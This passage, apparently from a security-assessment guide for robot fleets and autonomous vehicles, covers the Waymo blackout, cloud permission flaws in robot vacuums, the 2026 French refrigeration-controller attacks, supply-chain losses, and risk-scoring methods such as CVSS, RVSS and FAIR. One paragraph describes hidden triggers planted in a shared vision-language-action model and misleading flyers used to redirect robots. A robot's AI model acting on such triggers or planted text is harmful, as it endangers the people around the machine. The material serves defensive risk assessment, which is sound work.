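The blackout is direct evidence for most of an attack path. Dark traffic lights led the cars to send requests, the requests formed a queue, and cars waiting in the queue blocked emergency crews. Somebody who caused a power cut, or switched off only the traffic lights, could have started the same sequence in December 2025 without tampering with a car. It is uncertain whether this would still work, because Waymo has changed its software and apparently nobody has tested the change in public on that scale.

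An attacker could also target the help that stranded cars rely on. Ransomware at an assistance centre would leave fewer people to answer requests, and a flood of false calls could keep dispatchers from reaching the hotline. The outage showed the effects of an overloaded centre and a busy hotline, but not how hard it would be to cause either deliberately, so an assessor should mark the success of either attack as an assumption.

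Senator Markey has raised the possibility that hostile people could physically take over an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of cars (MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his letter). About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. On present evidence, "driver-like control" overstates what they have, since Waymo says that they only give advice, which the car can reject.

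Waymo's cars don't always reject bad advice from remote assistants. Senator Markey's office cites an official investigation into one that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after an assistant gave it incorrect information. An intruder at the assistance centre might therefore cause some dangerous movements, but probably couldn't steer cars at will. The same intrusion at Tesla would give more direct control, because its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, which is fast enough to kill somebody.

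Waymo's new blackout message to its fleet also needs protection. If an intruder sent a false one, the cars should still treat any dark signal as a four-way stop, so the immediate effect might be small. Blocking the message during a real blackout could be worse, because it might bring back the queue of requests seen in December. Nobody appears to have demonstrated either attack. Waymo could safely test the effect of blocking by withholding the message from a few cars on a closed course, counting their requests, and calculating the queue for a full fleet.

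Timing would probably matter more to an attacker than the number of cars. Three cars stopped in front of a fire station during a fire could lead to deaths, whereas twenty stopped across a city at four in the morning are a nuisance. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department says that Waymo's cars already frequently block access to the department's stations. An assessor should therefore map fire stations, hospital entrances and the main evacuation routes, and count how many cars could be near each at the busiest time.

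### Smaller robots among crowds

When delivery robots, security robots or humanoids stop in a public space, the main concern is people who have no room to move. The robots can't block a fire engine for long, since two people can usually drag one aside. A delivery robot 60 cm wide that stops on a pavement 1.5 metres wide leaves 90 cm, which is enough for many wheelchairs. If a second robot of the same width stops beside it, only 30 cm remains and a wheelchair user has to go into the road. An order that stops a whole fleet should also make the robots keep apart and leave dropped kerbs clear.

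In a dense crowd, people may not be able to step back from a humanoid that falls or swings an arm, and those who do may push others over. A security robot could also cause a crush without touching anybody, for example if an attacker used its loudspeaker to announce a fire and direct everyone to one exit. This is an inference, not based on a known case. Organisers of a large event can cheaply rule out much of the danger by putting up a barrier that keeps the crowd out of a falling humanoid's reach and making sure that the robots can't broadcast evacuation orders.

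## Assessing how a failure spreads to fleets, suppliers and states

The San Francisco blackout stopped hundreds of cars because they all relied on the same assistants. Robots at separate sites can share weaknesses that are harder to notice. An intruder may pass from one robot to the next by radio, reach thousands through a manufacturer's cloud service, or find the same flaw at every site that uses a particular component or AI model. A failure can also spread without reaching another computer, as when a factory shuts down and stops buying parts. An assessor therefore has to find out what one compromised robot could do, how many others could fail for the same reason, and whether the spare machines and outside help in the recovery plan would fail with them.

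### From one robot to the next

An attack can spread directly between robots only if they are close together and have the same flaw. Laflamme passed his attack from one Unitree G1 to another, but only in one room. *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes demonstrations at GEEKCon in Shanghai in which voice commands and short-range wireless attacks took over robots and spread to nearby ones, including some that nobody was using. The company compares the result to a "physical botnet", a group of hijacked robots under one attacker's command. Such a botnet is possible in principle, but nobody appears to have measured how an attack of this kind would spread through a working fleet.

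An assessor can work out what would make an outbreak die down by estimating how many others each compromised robot passes the attack to, on average, before staff isolate it. If that average is 0.8, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches an average of five, including the first, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on adds up to 5. If it is 2, the attack reaches 63 robots after five rounds, provided the site has that many. Robots that charge side by side overnight are probably the worst case. Parking them farther apart, turning Bluetooth off outside maintenance and detecting the first compromised robot sooner all lower the average.

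### Through a shared cloud service

If every robot takes commands from the manufacturer's server, being far from an attacker does not protect it. For each command, the server has to check whether the sender is authorized to control that particular robot. In 2026, researchers found that two makers of robot vacuum cleaners had got this check wrong.

In February, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal was writing an app to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller when he accidentally found that DJI's servers gave him floor plans, live camera pictures and remote control of other people's machines. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that 6,700 vacuums were under his control, but does not say how many he moved. DJI said it was already working on a fix, and it released updates, but some problems remained at the time, including a way to watch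 video without the security PIN.

The number of machines involved is clearer in the Shark case. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark vacuums and used the digital certificate from one to command the other. The researcher then watched one region of the cloud service for 24 hours and counted the machines that appeared there.

| | Seen or within reach | Gave a reply linked to the command feature | Shown to obey another device's credentials |
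|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | About 6,700 | Not reported | Number not reported |
| Shark | Over 1.5 million | About 674,000 | 1 |

The last column lists only one Shark vacuum, but many others would probably have accepted commands too, because the fault was in the permissions that the cloud service gave to each certificate. The figure of 674,000 is an upper limit for one region, not a count of hijacked vacuums. An assessor who reports the largest number as "robots compromised" would overstate the finding more than a millionfold.

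SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw on its servers in July, so owners did not have to install anything. A shared cloud service can therefore speed up the repair as much as the attack. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. However, someone did misuse an Ecovacs vacuum to shout obscenities and racial slurs at the people in the house. Recorded Future treats that incident as an early warning.

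A vacuum can do little physical damage, but heavier robots use similar connections. Recorded Future describes an undocumented remote-access service in the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. An attacker could use an exposed web interface to locate these robots around the world and watch the cameras of any that were online. The attacker could also take full control of a robot if its owner had kept the default password.

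A site with two robots of the same model can ask the manufacturer for permission to repeat the Shark test, which checks whether one robot's credentials give any access to the other. The test doesn't cover a takeover of the server itself, which would let an intruder send valid commands to every robot. In that case the robots' own safety functions have to prevent injuries. A fleet that passes the hostile-computer test might still stop everywhere at once, and the site has to plan for that separately.

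### Through a shared component

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers heated refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of French supermarkets. The attack did not involve robots, but it shows that attackers can cause physical damage at hundreds of sites in one night through a few kinds of controller. They reached the controllers, made by Danfoss, Copeland and Copeland's brand Dixell, through web pages open to the internet. They removed the limit on defrosting, which normally runs for about two hours a day, and turned off the temperature alarms, according to Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026). Some units reached 50 °C, and about 20 fires broke out.

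A few days earlier, the company IPinfo had scanned the internet for Danfoss dashboards and found 1,331 in France, more than in the rest of the world combined, according to *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français*. The share running software with known flaws was about the same in France (85%) as elsewhere (84%), so French shops had not been unusually careless about updates.

Some of the chains would have struggled to discover this from their own records. The head of Coopérative U said that its stores got the controllers from their refrigeration contractors, not directly from Danfoss. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that the controllers were online so that contractors could monitor temperatures remotely. A list of direct suppliers would therefore have omitted Danfoss, whose controllers the stores had in common. A robot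 operator has the same problem if its arms, carts and cleaning machines come from three companies that all use one maker's wireless module.

A second wave on 1 and 2 November hit retailers in at least 12 European countries. British retailers largely escaped because Danfoss is less popular in Britain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw*. Cold rooms at three French blood banks also warmed up after someone compromised one of their equipment providers, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026).

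Three weeks had not been long enough to protect everyone. A Belgian contractor had been working on its customers' refrigerators since the first attack, but the units needed physical modifications, according to ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*. Following the advice in that title would have limited the damage whatever the flaw. If a simple thermostat with no connection to the controller cut the heater's power above a set temperature, an attacker could still spoil some food but would be much less able to start a fire. The equivalent for a robot is a speed or force limit that no network message can raise.

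An AI model can also be a shared component. Two manufacturers may build very different robots around the same vision-language-action model, and a hidden trigger in that model would work on both. A misleading flyer has to be placed in front of each robot, but an attacker could send a trigger word to many sites in the text of ordinary orders. This shared risk is inferred from laboratory attacks on single models. To find such overlaps, an operator has to ask its suppliers which model each robot runs and who trained it.

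### How many stores, and how much money

Published counts of the French stores affected vary widely. Around midday on 12 October, the first reports gave 150 to 200 Intermarché stores and almost 100 Coopérative U stores (Digital Journal, *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown*, 2026). Reuters then reported a total of about 350 (The Straits Times, *French supermarkets’ cyber insurance unlikely to cover food losses, insurers say*). On 13 October, the finance minister told parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets (KSL, *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*).

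Much of the difference comes from timing. Intermarché's owner later reported 300 affected stores, including its Netto shops, while Coopérative U and Carrefour reported 80 each. That total of 460 leaves about 240 for Monoprix, Leclerc and everyone else, which makes 700 plausible, and the French authorities still used that figure a month later. An affected store did not necessarily lose its food, and most of the 80 Coopérative U stores kept their refrigeration running. Attackers probably reached about 700 sites and spoiled food at a smaller, unknown number.

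The loss is less certain. Thierry Cotillard, the president of Intermarché's owner, estimated on the first day that the total could reach tens of millions of euros. He also expected a legal battle over who should pay, so his company had an interest in a high figure. The manager of one Intermarché in Normandy threw away food worth 3,000 euros and had the equipment running again the same day. If all 700 sites had lost that much, the total would be 2.1 million euros. A total of 20 million would require an average loss of almost 29,000 euros per site.

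One Swedish store in the November wave lost goods worth several hundred thousand kronor (tens of thousands of euros), so an average of 29,000 euros is possible for larger shops. Fire damage, ruined equipment and lost sales would add to the total. Until the chains publish their accounts, an assessor should use a range from a few million to a few tens of millions. For a single site, the difference between the Norman and Swedish stores' losses is more useful than any average, because it probably depends on things the site can influence, such as how soon somebody notices the alarm.

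### Through suppliers and customers

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) disclosed a cyberattack on 2 September 2025 and shut down its own systems to contain it. Mathur reports that manufacturing resumed in stages from 8 October and returned to normal by mid-November. The factories were therefore idle for about five weeks and took roughly as long again to recover. The attack could harm suppliers without reaching their computers, since a firm that made seats for JLR would have lost its orders however good its own security was.

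The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades the economic damage from cyberattacks, estimated that the attack on JLR cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The centre modelled the output lost by JLR, its suppliers and its dealers, rather than adding up losses from their accounts, and gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It expected JLR to bear more than half the cost. That would leave less than £950 million for the others, or under £190,000 each on average, but the average is a poor guide to the losses of a small supplier that sold nearly everything to JLR.

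JLR's own results give a much lower figure, £196 million in exceptional costs for the quarter. The two figures are compatible because exceptional costs include items such as the response to the attack but exclude the lost profit on cars that JLR never built. Revenue fell by about £1.5 billion, or 24%, to £4.9 billion. This drop doesn't measure the loss either, because JLR also saved the cost of materials and other factors contributed to the fall.

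A supplier can estimate how long it would survive such a stoppage. Suppose it has fixed costs of 200,000 euros a week and one customer provides 70% of its sales. If that customer stops ordering, the supplier loses the income that covered about 140,000 euros of those weekly costs, and 500,000 euros in cash lasts about three and a half weeks. JLR's factories stood still for longer than that, so a supplier in this position could run out of cash even if its own robots worked perfectly throughout.

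Customers also depend on their suppliers. In September 2025, ransomware disrupted check-in software from Collins Aerospace at several European airports, and Brussels cancelled 60 of its 550 flights on one day. An operator of robots should therefore identify which outside services would stop its work if they were unavailable for five weeks, including services with no connection to the robots, such as the one that prints customs papers.

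### The chance of losing every site

Safety engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, the beta-factor model, which they developed for duplicate equipment. A common-cause failure is one in which several units fail together because they share a component, service, model or supply. Let Q be the chance that an attacker compromises a given site in a year. Let β be the fraction of that chance that comes from events which hit every site. For n sites:

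P(all n sites) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared event, and the second is the chance that every site suffers a separate compromise in the same year.

If ten sites each have a 4% yearly chance of compromise, and a quarter of each site's compromises come from shared events, the first term is 0.25 × 0.04, or 1%. The second is 0.03¹⁰, which is negligible, so the chance of losing all ten in a year is about 1%. If the sites were independent, that chance would be 0.04¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

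| Shared fraction, β | Chance of losing all ten sites in a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000000001% | 100 trillion years |
| 1% | 0.04% | 2,500 years |
| 5% | 0.2% | 500 years |
| 25% | 1% | 100 years |
| 50% | 2% | 50 years |

The average number of compromised sites is 0.4 a year in every row, so it doesn't show the difference between them. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is lower with the shared cause, at 27% compared with 34%, because some compromises happen together. A company that counted the years with at least one compromise would therefore think the riskier arrangement was slightly safer.

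Adding sites does little to reduce the chance that all of them fail together. With β at 25%, that chance is 1.09% for two sites and 1% for ten. Splitting the services they share helps much more. If five of the ten sites used a different cloud service and a different contractor, and the two groups were independent, all ten would fail together only if shared events struck both groups, a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But the chance of losing at least five sites would rise to about 2%, since either of two services could now fail. The company would also have to pay for two systems and train people on both. The split is worth making if five sites can carry the essential work of ten, but probably not otherwise.

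All of this depends on β, which is hard to estimate. If a shared event has a 1% chance of happening each year, a company has about a 90% chance of going a decade without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 1% would take about 300 years without an event. For worn bearings, engineers can pool records from thousands of similar machines. Records of attacks are much poorer, partly because nobody may notice a compromise that causes no damage. Help Net Security describes refrigeration controllers that someone had hijacked to send spam, and that could have kept sending it for weeks or months.

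The attacker's aims also affect β. A ransomware gang may be content with one victim that pays, while an attacker who wants to spread fear has reason to hit as many sites as possible. An estimate of β may therefore become outdated even if no equipment changes. An update can also change β by removing a flaw from every site or adding one.

Incident records are also easy to misread. In the example with β at 25%, the ten sites together average 0.3 separate compromises and 0.01 shared events a year, so only about one incident in 31 is shared. If a quarter of recorded incidents were shared and each site still had a 4% chance of compromise, the chance of losing all ten would be about 3% rather than 1%.

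Real events seldom affect everyone. The October attack reached about 7% of French supermarkets and 4% of Coopérative U's stores. The model is more accurate if the assessor applies it only to sites that have the same controller, connected in the same way, and treats the rest as a separate group. Trying a low and a high value of β, such as 5% and 50%, then shows whether the decision changes. A company that could not survive losing all ten sites should probably act at either value, while one that could manage by hand for a month may not need a more precise estimate.

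### What a robot could reveal to a foreign state

A robot with cameras, microphones and a laser scanner collects data about its surroundings in order to work, and a foreign government might want that data. The Unitree G1 has the best-documented data flows of any humanoid. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, a research institute in Prague, summarises two studies published in 2025 by Alias Robotics, the security company that built the Akerbeltz ransomware prototype. The studies found that the robot sent data to remote servers every five minutes. The messages reportedly included battery status, motor positions, motion sensor readings and a list of running programs.

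The researchers also found more than 40 data streams available inside the robot that it could have collected and sent, including sound, camera pictures and laser maps. Recorded Future writes in one place that the G1 was transmitting audio and video, but elsewhere says only that the data potentially included them. The more cautious wording fits CIIRC's account better. CIIRC also stresses that the direct evidence comes mainly from these two studies, and that nobody has repeated them on a large scale across all versions of the robot's software.

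Even routine data can be sensitive. Readings of motor positions and battery levels every five minutes would show when a factory was running, how hard it was working, and when it stopped. This might matter in a munitions plant, though it hardly matters in a hotel corridor.

A site can measure the traffic from its own robot, starting when it first switches the robot on. Even if encryption hides the content, the site can use the amount of data to judge what the robot might be sending. Compressed speech at 16 kilobits a second adds up to about 7 megabytes an hour, and modest video at 1 megabit a second adds up to about 450 megabytes. If the robot sends only a few kilobytes every five minutes, it is not sending live sound or video. It could still store recordings and send them later, or send a map or a written transcript, which are much smaller. The measurement should therefore run for several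 weeks and cover at least one software update.

### The power to stop machines

On 9 November 2026, France attributed the refrigeration attack to units of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, mainly one called Shahid Kaveh, according to Poireault's *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (2026). The government called it the first campaign on French territory carried out purely for sabotage. Investigators cited internet addresses in Iran, traces of Farsi and methods that matched the group's earlier attacks. Iran denies involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, and no court has ruled on the evidence. French officials have not attributed the November wave.

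Accusing a state of an attack may also determine who pays for the losses. Insurers told Reuters that cyber policies usually exclude spoiled food, and one underwriter said they typically do not cover acts of war.

If France is right, a state was willing to damage ordinary shops in a country far from any battlefield. But the attackers used controllers from a Danish company and an American one, apparently without help from either, so a rule against equipment from hostile countries would have made no difference. Such a rule instead addresses the danger that a government could order a manufacturer on its territory to stop the robots it has sold abroad. The manufacturer's servers would send a valid command or a properly signed update, which would pass the robots' authentication checks.

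A supplier's government could also forbid it to provide updates and spare parts. The robots would keep working at first. Suppose one of a factory's 100 arms breaks down each month and needs a part from abroad. With 12 such parts in stock, the factory can work normally for a year, which may be long enough to find another supplier. Finding out what happens without updates is more urgent. Danfoss had stopped updating its older controllers for ordinary commercial reasons, but shops kept using them, and they were among the equipment the attackers took over.

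The largest strategic loss would be a country's ability to make what it needs. JLR's stoppage shows how much the loss of one manufacturer can cost. A hostile state might try to stop several at once during a crisis, when the country needs ammunition or medicines. Factories that could otherwise take over the work might be stopped too, because they use the same robots. Something partly similar happened in Poland in December 2025, when attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and tried to damage the software in their controllers. According to Mathur, electricity generation continued, although some sites lost communications.

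The response to an attack can stop a factory even if the attack does not. Recorded Future imagines a munitions maker that buys 100 humanoids from abroad. Attackers within Bluetooth range order one of them into a restricted area, and the command spreads to every robot within ten metres. Security experts then find that all 100 robots have been sending data abroad, and the company removes them, which stops output for weeks. An operator can test how it would cope with such a removal by timing how long it would take to replace its robots with people and counting how many of its staff still know how to do the work.

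### Restrictions on foreign robots and their cost

American restrictions began with drones. SlashGear reports that the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new DJI models and drone components, and that DJI sued in February 2026. Politicians have since pushed the government to name Unitree a supply-chain risk. In March 2026, the Senate was considering a limited ban on federal purchases of Chinese robots, according to an analysis cited by Recorded Future. Such a ban would not stop a private hospital from buying a Unitree G1.

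Poland has barred vehicles with many sensors from military sites to reduce the risk of spying. China's military had already banned Tesla cars from its compounds in 2021 because of their cameras, according to press reports at the time. These rules restrict where a machine may go rather than who may buy it, and they place little burden on anyone outside those sites.

Opponents of wider bans can cite the lack of much public evidence that any state has misused commercial robots. The G1 studies show that data leaves the robot, but not that a government reads it. CIIRC says that present knowledge does not make every humanoid a spy. Recorded Future thinks a major incident with such robots is almost certain within ten years, but this is a forecast, and the company sells threat intelligence. Supporters of bans can reply that a government able to misuse robots would be foolish to reveal it before a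 crisis. This is a fair point, although the same argument would justify excluding any supplier from any country.

Excluding foreign robots is also expensive. In Recorded Future's scenario, they cost about half as much as the American alternative, so a buyer with a fixed budget could get only about half as many American robots. Those robots may not be more secure, because a manufacturer's nationality indicates which government could give it orders, but not whether its engineers check permissions properly. Researchers found much the same mistake in the cloud services of DJI, a Chinese company, and SharkNinja, an American one, within a few months of each other.

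Exclusion therefore makes sense at sites where a map of the building is secret, or where a robot's sudden stop in a crisis would endanger the country. Elsewhere, a buyer can reduce most of the same risk by requiring that the robot work without its manufacturer's cloud. CIIRC notes that a fully disconnected G1 loses remote management and some AI functions, so the buyer should test the robot offline before signing the contract. If it still does its job after a month with the outside connection blocked, the manufacturer's government can't switch it off from abroad or receive live data from it during that time. If it stops working, the buyer has found a dependence that would also matter if the manufacturer went bankrupt.

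## Estimating likelihood and cost

Tracing attack paths and their consequences usually reveals more weaknesses than the operator can afford to fix in one year. To choose which to fix, the operator has to estimate how likely each attack is and what it would cost. Many operators instead rank weaknesses by their published severity scores, which measure neither likelihood nor cost.

### What a severity score measures

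Scores such as the 9.8 for the MiR robot's safety controller come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an association that supports computer security response teams. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that the base score, the number people usually publish, measures severity, not risk. The base score combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much control the attacker gains over a computer and its data.

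In version 3, the calculation for a flaw whose effects stay within one system is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The first four terms describe how close the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what access rights it needs (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI). Each is higher when the attack is easier. C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The score is zero if the impact is zero.

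The CVSS formula has no term for what the computer controls, so very different harms can get the same score. Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014) gives it 7.5. The flaw that allows a Bluetooth takeover of the Unitree G1 humanoid also gets 7.5 in version 3, according to INCIBE.

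| | Heartbleed | Unitree G1 takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Anywhere on the internet | Within Bluetooth range |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Impact | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Base score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Possible harm | Stolen data | Stolen data, or a hand crushed by the robot |

The G1 has the higher impact score because the intruder can read, alter and block everything on its computer. An equally complete takeover of an office printer over Bluetooth would get the same score, 5.9.

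People also apply CVSS inconsistently. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% changed a severity rating. Most participants still found CVSS useful, and it does work for a rough first sorting. But the difference between a score of 7.7 and one of 7.5 isn't a good reason to repair one robot before another.

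### A scoring system for robots

Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), which changes version 3 of CVSS in four main ways:

- It adds a safety term, H, which is 0.35 if the flaw could hurt people, 0.15 if it could damage the surroundings, and 0 if it could do neither or nobody knows.
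- It multiplies exploitability by an age factor, Y, which rises from 1.0 for a new flaw to 1.5 for one that people have known about for over three years.
- It treats physical access as easier. CVSS gives it a low value of 0.2, which suits a server in a locked room. RVSS uses 0.62 for a robot in a public place and 0.4 for one in a restricted area such as a warehouse.
- It scores flaws in shared software by their reasonable worst effect on a robot, where CVSS might give zero.

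The new formulas are:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI × Y

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) + 1.2H]

The next table shows the G1 flaw scored both ways. CERT.hr, the Croatian computer emergency response team, lists part-scores for the flaw that correspond to a complex attack by someone nearby who needs no login and no help from a user. The RVSS column is based on the assumptions that the robot works near people and that the flaw is less than a year old.

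| | CVSS version 3 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62 | 1.62 × 1.1 = 1.78 |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87 | 6.42 × (0.915 + 0.42) = 8.57 |
| Sum | 7.49 | 10.35 |
| Score | 7.5 | 10.0 |

RVSS therefore separates the humanoid from the printer, which would score 7.7. However, it adds the same 2.7 points for possible harm to people whether the robot could bruise a foot or kill several patients. Because scores are capped at 10, almost any flaw that could harm people and would otherwise score 7.3 or more scores 10.

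Two of the four examples in the paper show the problem:

| Flaw | CVSS version 3 | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| No login needed to control Robotis educational robots | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Command injection in a VGo telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
| Takeover of a Universal Robots arm | 10 | 10 |
| Fault in ROS 2 communication software | 0 | 5.9 |

The lower score for the educational robots makes sense because they are small and usually out of strangers' reach. But the telepresence robot gets the same score as an industrial arm, even though Mayoral Vilches and colleagues say the telepresence robot poses little danger to anyone. CVSS at least ranks the arm higher. The 5.9 in the last row is based on the paper's assumption that the fault could give an attacker a way in, although the reported fault only made a program hang.

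The age factor is also questionable, although an old flaw may be easier to exploit because more people know about it. If a robot connected to the internet still had Heartbleed today, RVSS would score the flaw 9.5, half a point below the humanoid's score, even if it posed no danger to people. The paper also gives two values, 1.2 and 1.3, for flaws between one and three years old, so careful assessors could give the same flaw different scores.

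### What the current version of CVSS changed

In November 2023, FIRST released *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, which added ways to record a flaw's effect on safety. A manufacturer can attach a note that a flaw could injure people, but the note does not change the score. The operator can change the score by recording a safety effect at its own site. Under the specification, the operator should do this if someone could predictably suffer a major injury or worse.

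This answers about half of the complaint. The published score still leaves out safety, which is defensible because the manufacturer doesn't know whether its robot will work in a cage or beside a hospital bed. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, doesn't supply scores adjusted to a particular site either. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), which covers a flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2, includes a rating from the security company VulnCheck that uses the older version 3.1 and records no effect beyond the vulnerable system. An operator who copies that rating records nothing about how the flaw could affect the robot's movement.

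Version 4.0 also shares a weakness with RVSS. CERT/CC's *Safety* explains that a single value covers everything from a major injury to many deaths. A site that wants to prioritise the worst dangers still needs its own list of possible losses. FIRST says that threats to life and property and the money at stake are outside the scope of CVSS, and that organisations should consider them separately.

### From a score to a yearly loss

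Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method published by the standards body The Open Group, estimates risk by multiplying how often a loss will happen by how much it will cost. The frequency depends on how often someone attempts an attack and what share of attempts succeed. The cost includes direct losses, such as lost production, and losses from other people's reactions, such as fines or departing customers. Analysts give a range for every input instead of a single number, and software usually combines thousands of random draws from those ranges.

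In an example with invented figures, a compromised fleet manager stops a plant that loses 120,000 euros for each hour of downtime. A control that halves the downtime, such as a standby server with clean copies of the maps and tasks, would cost the company 90,000 euros a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts | One in ten years | One in five years | One in five years |
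| Share that succeed | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of a stoppage in a year | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Hours stopped | 24 | 60 | 120 |
| Cost of one stoppage | €2,880,000 | €7,200,000 | €14,400,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | €57,600 | €288,000 | €1,152,000 |
| Yearly saving from the control | €28,800 | €144,000 | €576,000 |
| Saving minus the control's cost | −€61,200 | €54,000 | €486,000 |

The control pays for itself in the middle and high cases but not in the low one. It breaks even at an expected loss of 180,000 euros a year, because it costs 90,000 euros a year and halves the loss. The high estimate is 20 times the low one because the chance is four times as high and the duration five times as long.

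With a break-even point, the managers need only decide whether the yearly chance of a stoppage is above a threshold, which is easier than agreeing on the chance itself. For a 60-hour stoppage, 180,000 euros corresponds to a threshold of 2.5%, or one stoppage in 40 years. The control is worth buying whether the true figure is 3% or 7%, so the managers don't have to agree on which is right. For a 24-hour stoppage the threshold is 6.25%, so finding out how long a restart takes could do more to settle the decision than another debate about attackers.

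If all nine combinations of the three chances and three durations are equally likely, the expected loss averages 380,800 euros. This is higher than in the middle case because the high values lie further from the middle than the low ones. The control saves more than it costs in six of the nine combinations, but its effect is also uncertain. In the middle case it has to cut downtime by at least 31% to be worth the money, and only a rehearsal can show whether it does.

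Even the high case may leave out the costliest event. Jaguar Land Rover's factories were idle for about five weeks in 2025. A stoppage that long would cost this plant roughly 100 million euros, so a one-in-500 chance each year would add about 200,000 euros to the expected annual loss. The company should also compare the cost of a single stoppage with its cash and insurance, because the expected loss of 288,000 euros a year is only an average. In most years it will lose nothing, and in a bad one it may lose 7.2 million.

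Injury should be left out of the cost total and given its own limit, because compensation would usually be too small to change a decision. Every option has to meet that limit, which might be that nobody who controls the fleet manager can disable a robot's protective stop. If the robots don't meet it, the plant has to fix them even if the fix saves no money. The limit also rules out a recovery plan that halves downtime by skipping the check of the safety controllers.

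### Attackers who respond to the defence

A plant can work out the cost of an hour's downtime from its accounts, but they don't show how likely an attack is. One starting point is the 2025 SANS survey, which found a yearly incident rate of 21.5%, with four in ten incidents disrupting operations. Together these give a yearly chance of a disruptive incident of about 9%. That figure covers every route into every kind of plant, so 8% for the fleet manager alone looks high for an average site.

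Another starting point is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-35027* puts this chance at 0.2% for an earlier Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree robots. The flaw's severity score is 7.3, but even a severe flaw can be rarely exploited. EPSS is trained on detected attacks, however, and few people monitor robots for intrusions. It also estimates the chance of an attack anywhere in the world, not at a particular plant.

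A deeper objection to all such figures is that an attacker may choose a route because nobody is watching it, whereas a bearing does not wear out faster because an engineer has stopped inspecting it. Past frequencies then reflect how attackers responded to the defences in place at the time.

An invented example shows how much it can cost to allocate monitoring by past attack frequency. A plant has one analyst, who can watch either the remote maintenance link or the Wi-Fi. An attack fails if the analyst is watching that entrance and succeeds otherwise. A successful attack costs 3 million euros through the link and 1 million through the Wi-Fi. In the past, nine in ten attacks came through the link, so the analyst watches it 90% of the time. An attacker who learns this will use the Wi-Fi and cause an expected loss of 900,000 euros. If the analyst instead watches the link 75% of the time, at unpredictable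 moments, the expected loss is 750,000 euros through either entrance, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

That balance is an equilibrium, a central idea of game theory. Zhu and colleagues recommend game theory for robot security because it models the attacker as someone who makes choices. It accounts for adaptation better than a table of past incidents, but the analyst still has to guess what the attacker wants and knows. The calculation also starts from an attack that is already under way, so it can't be used to estimate whether the yearly chance of one is 2% or 8%.

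An operator with a limited budget has to rank its risks somehow, so it has good reason to use estimates to decide the order of work, even though they may be inaccurate. If it buys the standby server and postpones new locks, it has judged one risk to be more urgent, whether or not it writes down a percentage. A written range at least lets a colleague challenge that judgment.

The reliability of an estimate based on past attacks depends on the attacker. Ransomware gangs attack many companies for money, so the rate of attacks on similar plants helps predict next year's risk. A state that wants to stop one munitions factory during a crisis may attack only once, and its earlier restraint is almost no evidence that it won't. An operator that might be such a target should not accept the risk of a catastrophic loss just because someone has estimated its likelihood at 0.1% a year.

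### Assuming the attack succeeds

The alternative, used in consequence-first procedures, is to assume that the attacker already controls the fleet manager and design the plant so that the result is tolerable. The assessment then no longer depends on the probability of compromise, its least reliable number. This approach works best where a simple physical measure, such as the hospital cart's low gearing, rules out the loss.

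Stoppages are harder to rule out. No gear or switch keeps a plant running without its fleet manager, so the company has to pay for spare capacity and decide how much to buy. In the middle case, the standby server would save 30 hours, or 3.6 million euros, each time an attacker stopped the plant. The server would cost 90,000 euros a year, which adds up to 3.6 million over 40 years. It is therefore worth buying if a stoppage is likely more than once in 40 years, the same 2.5% threshold as before.

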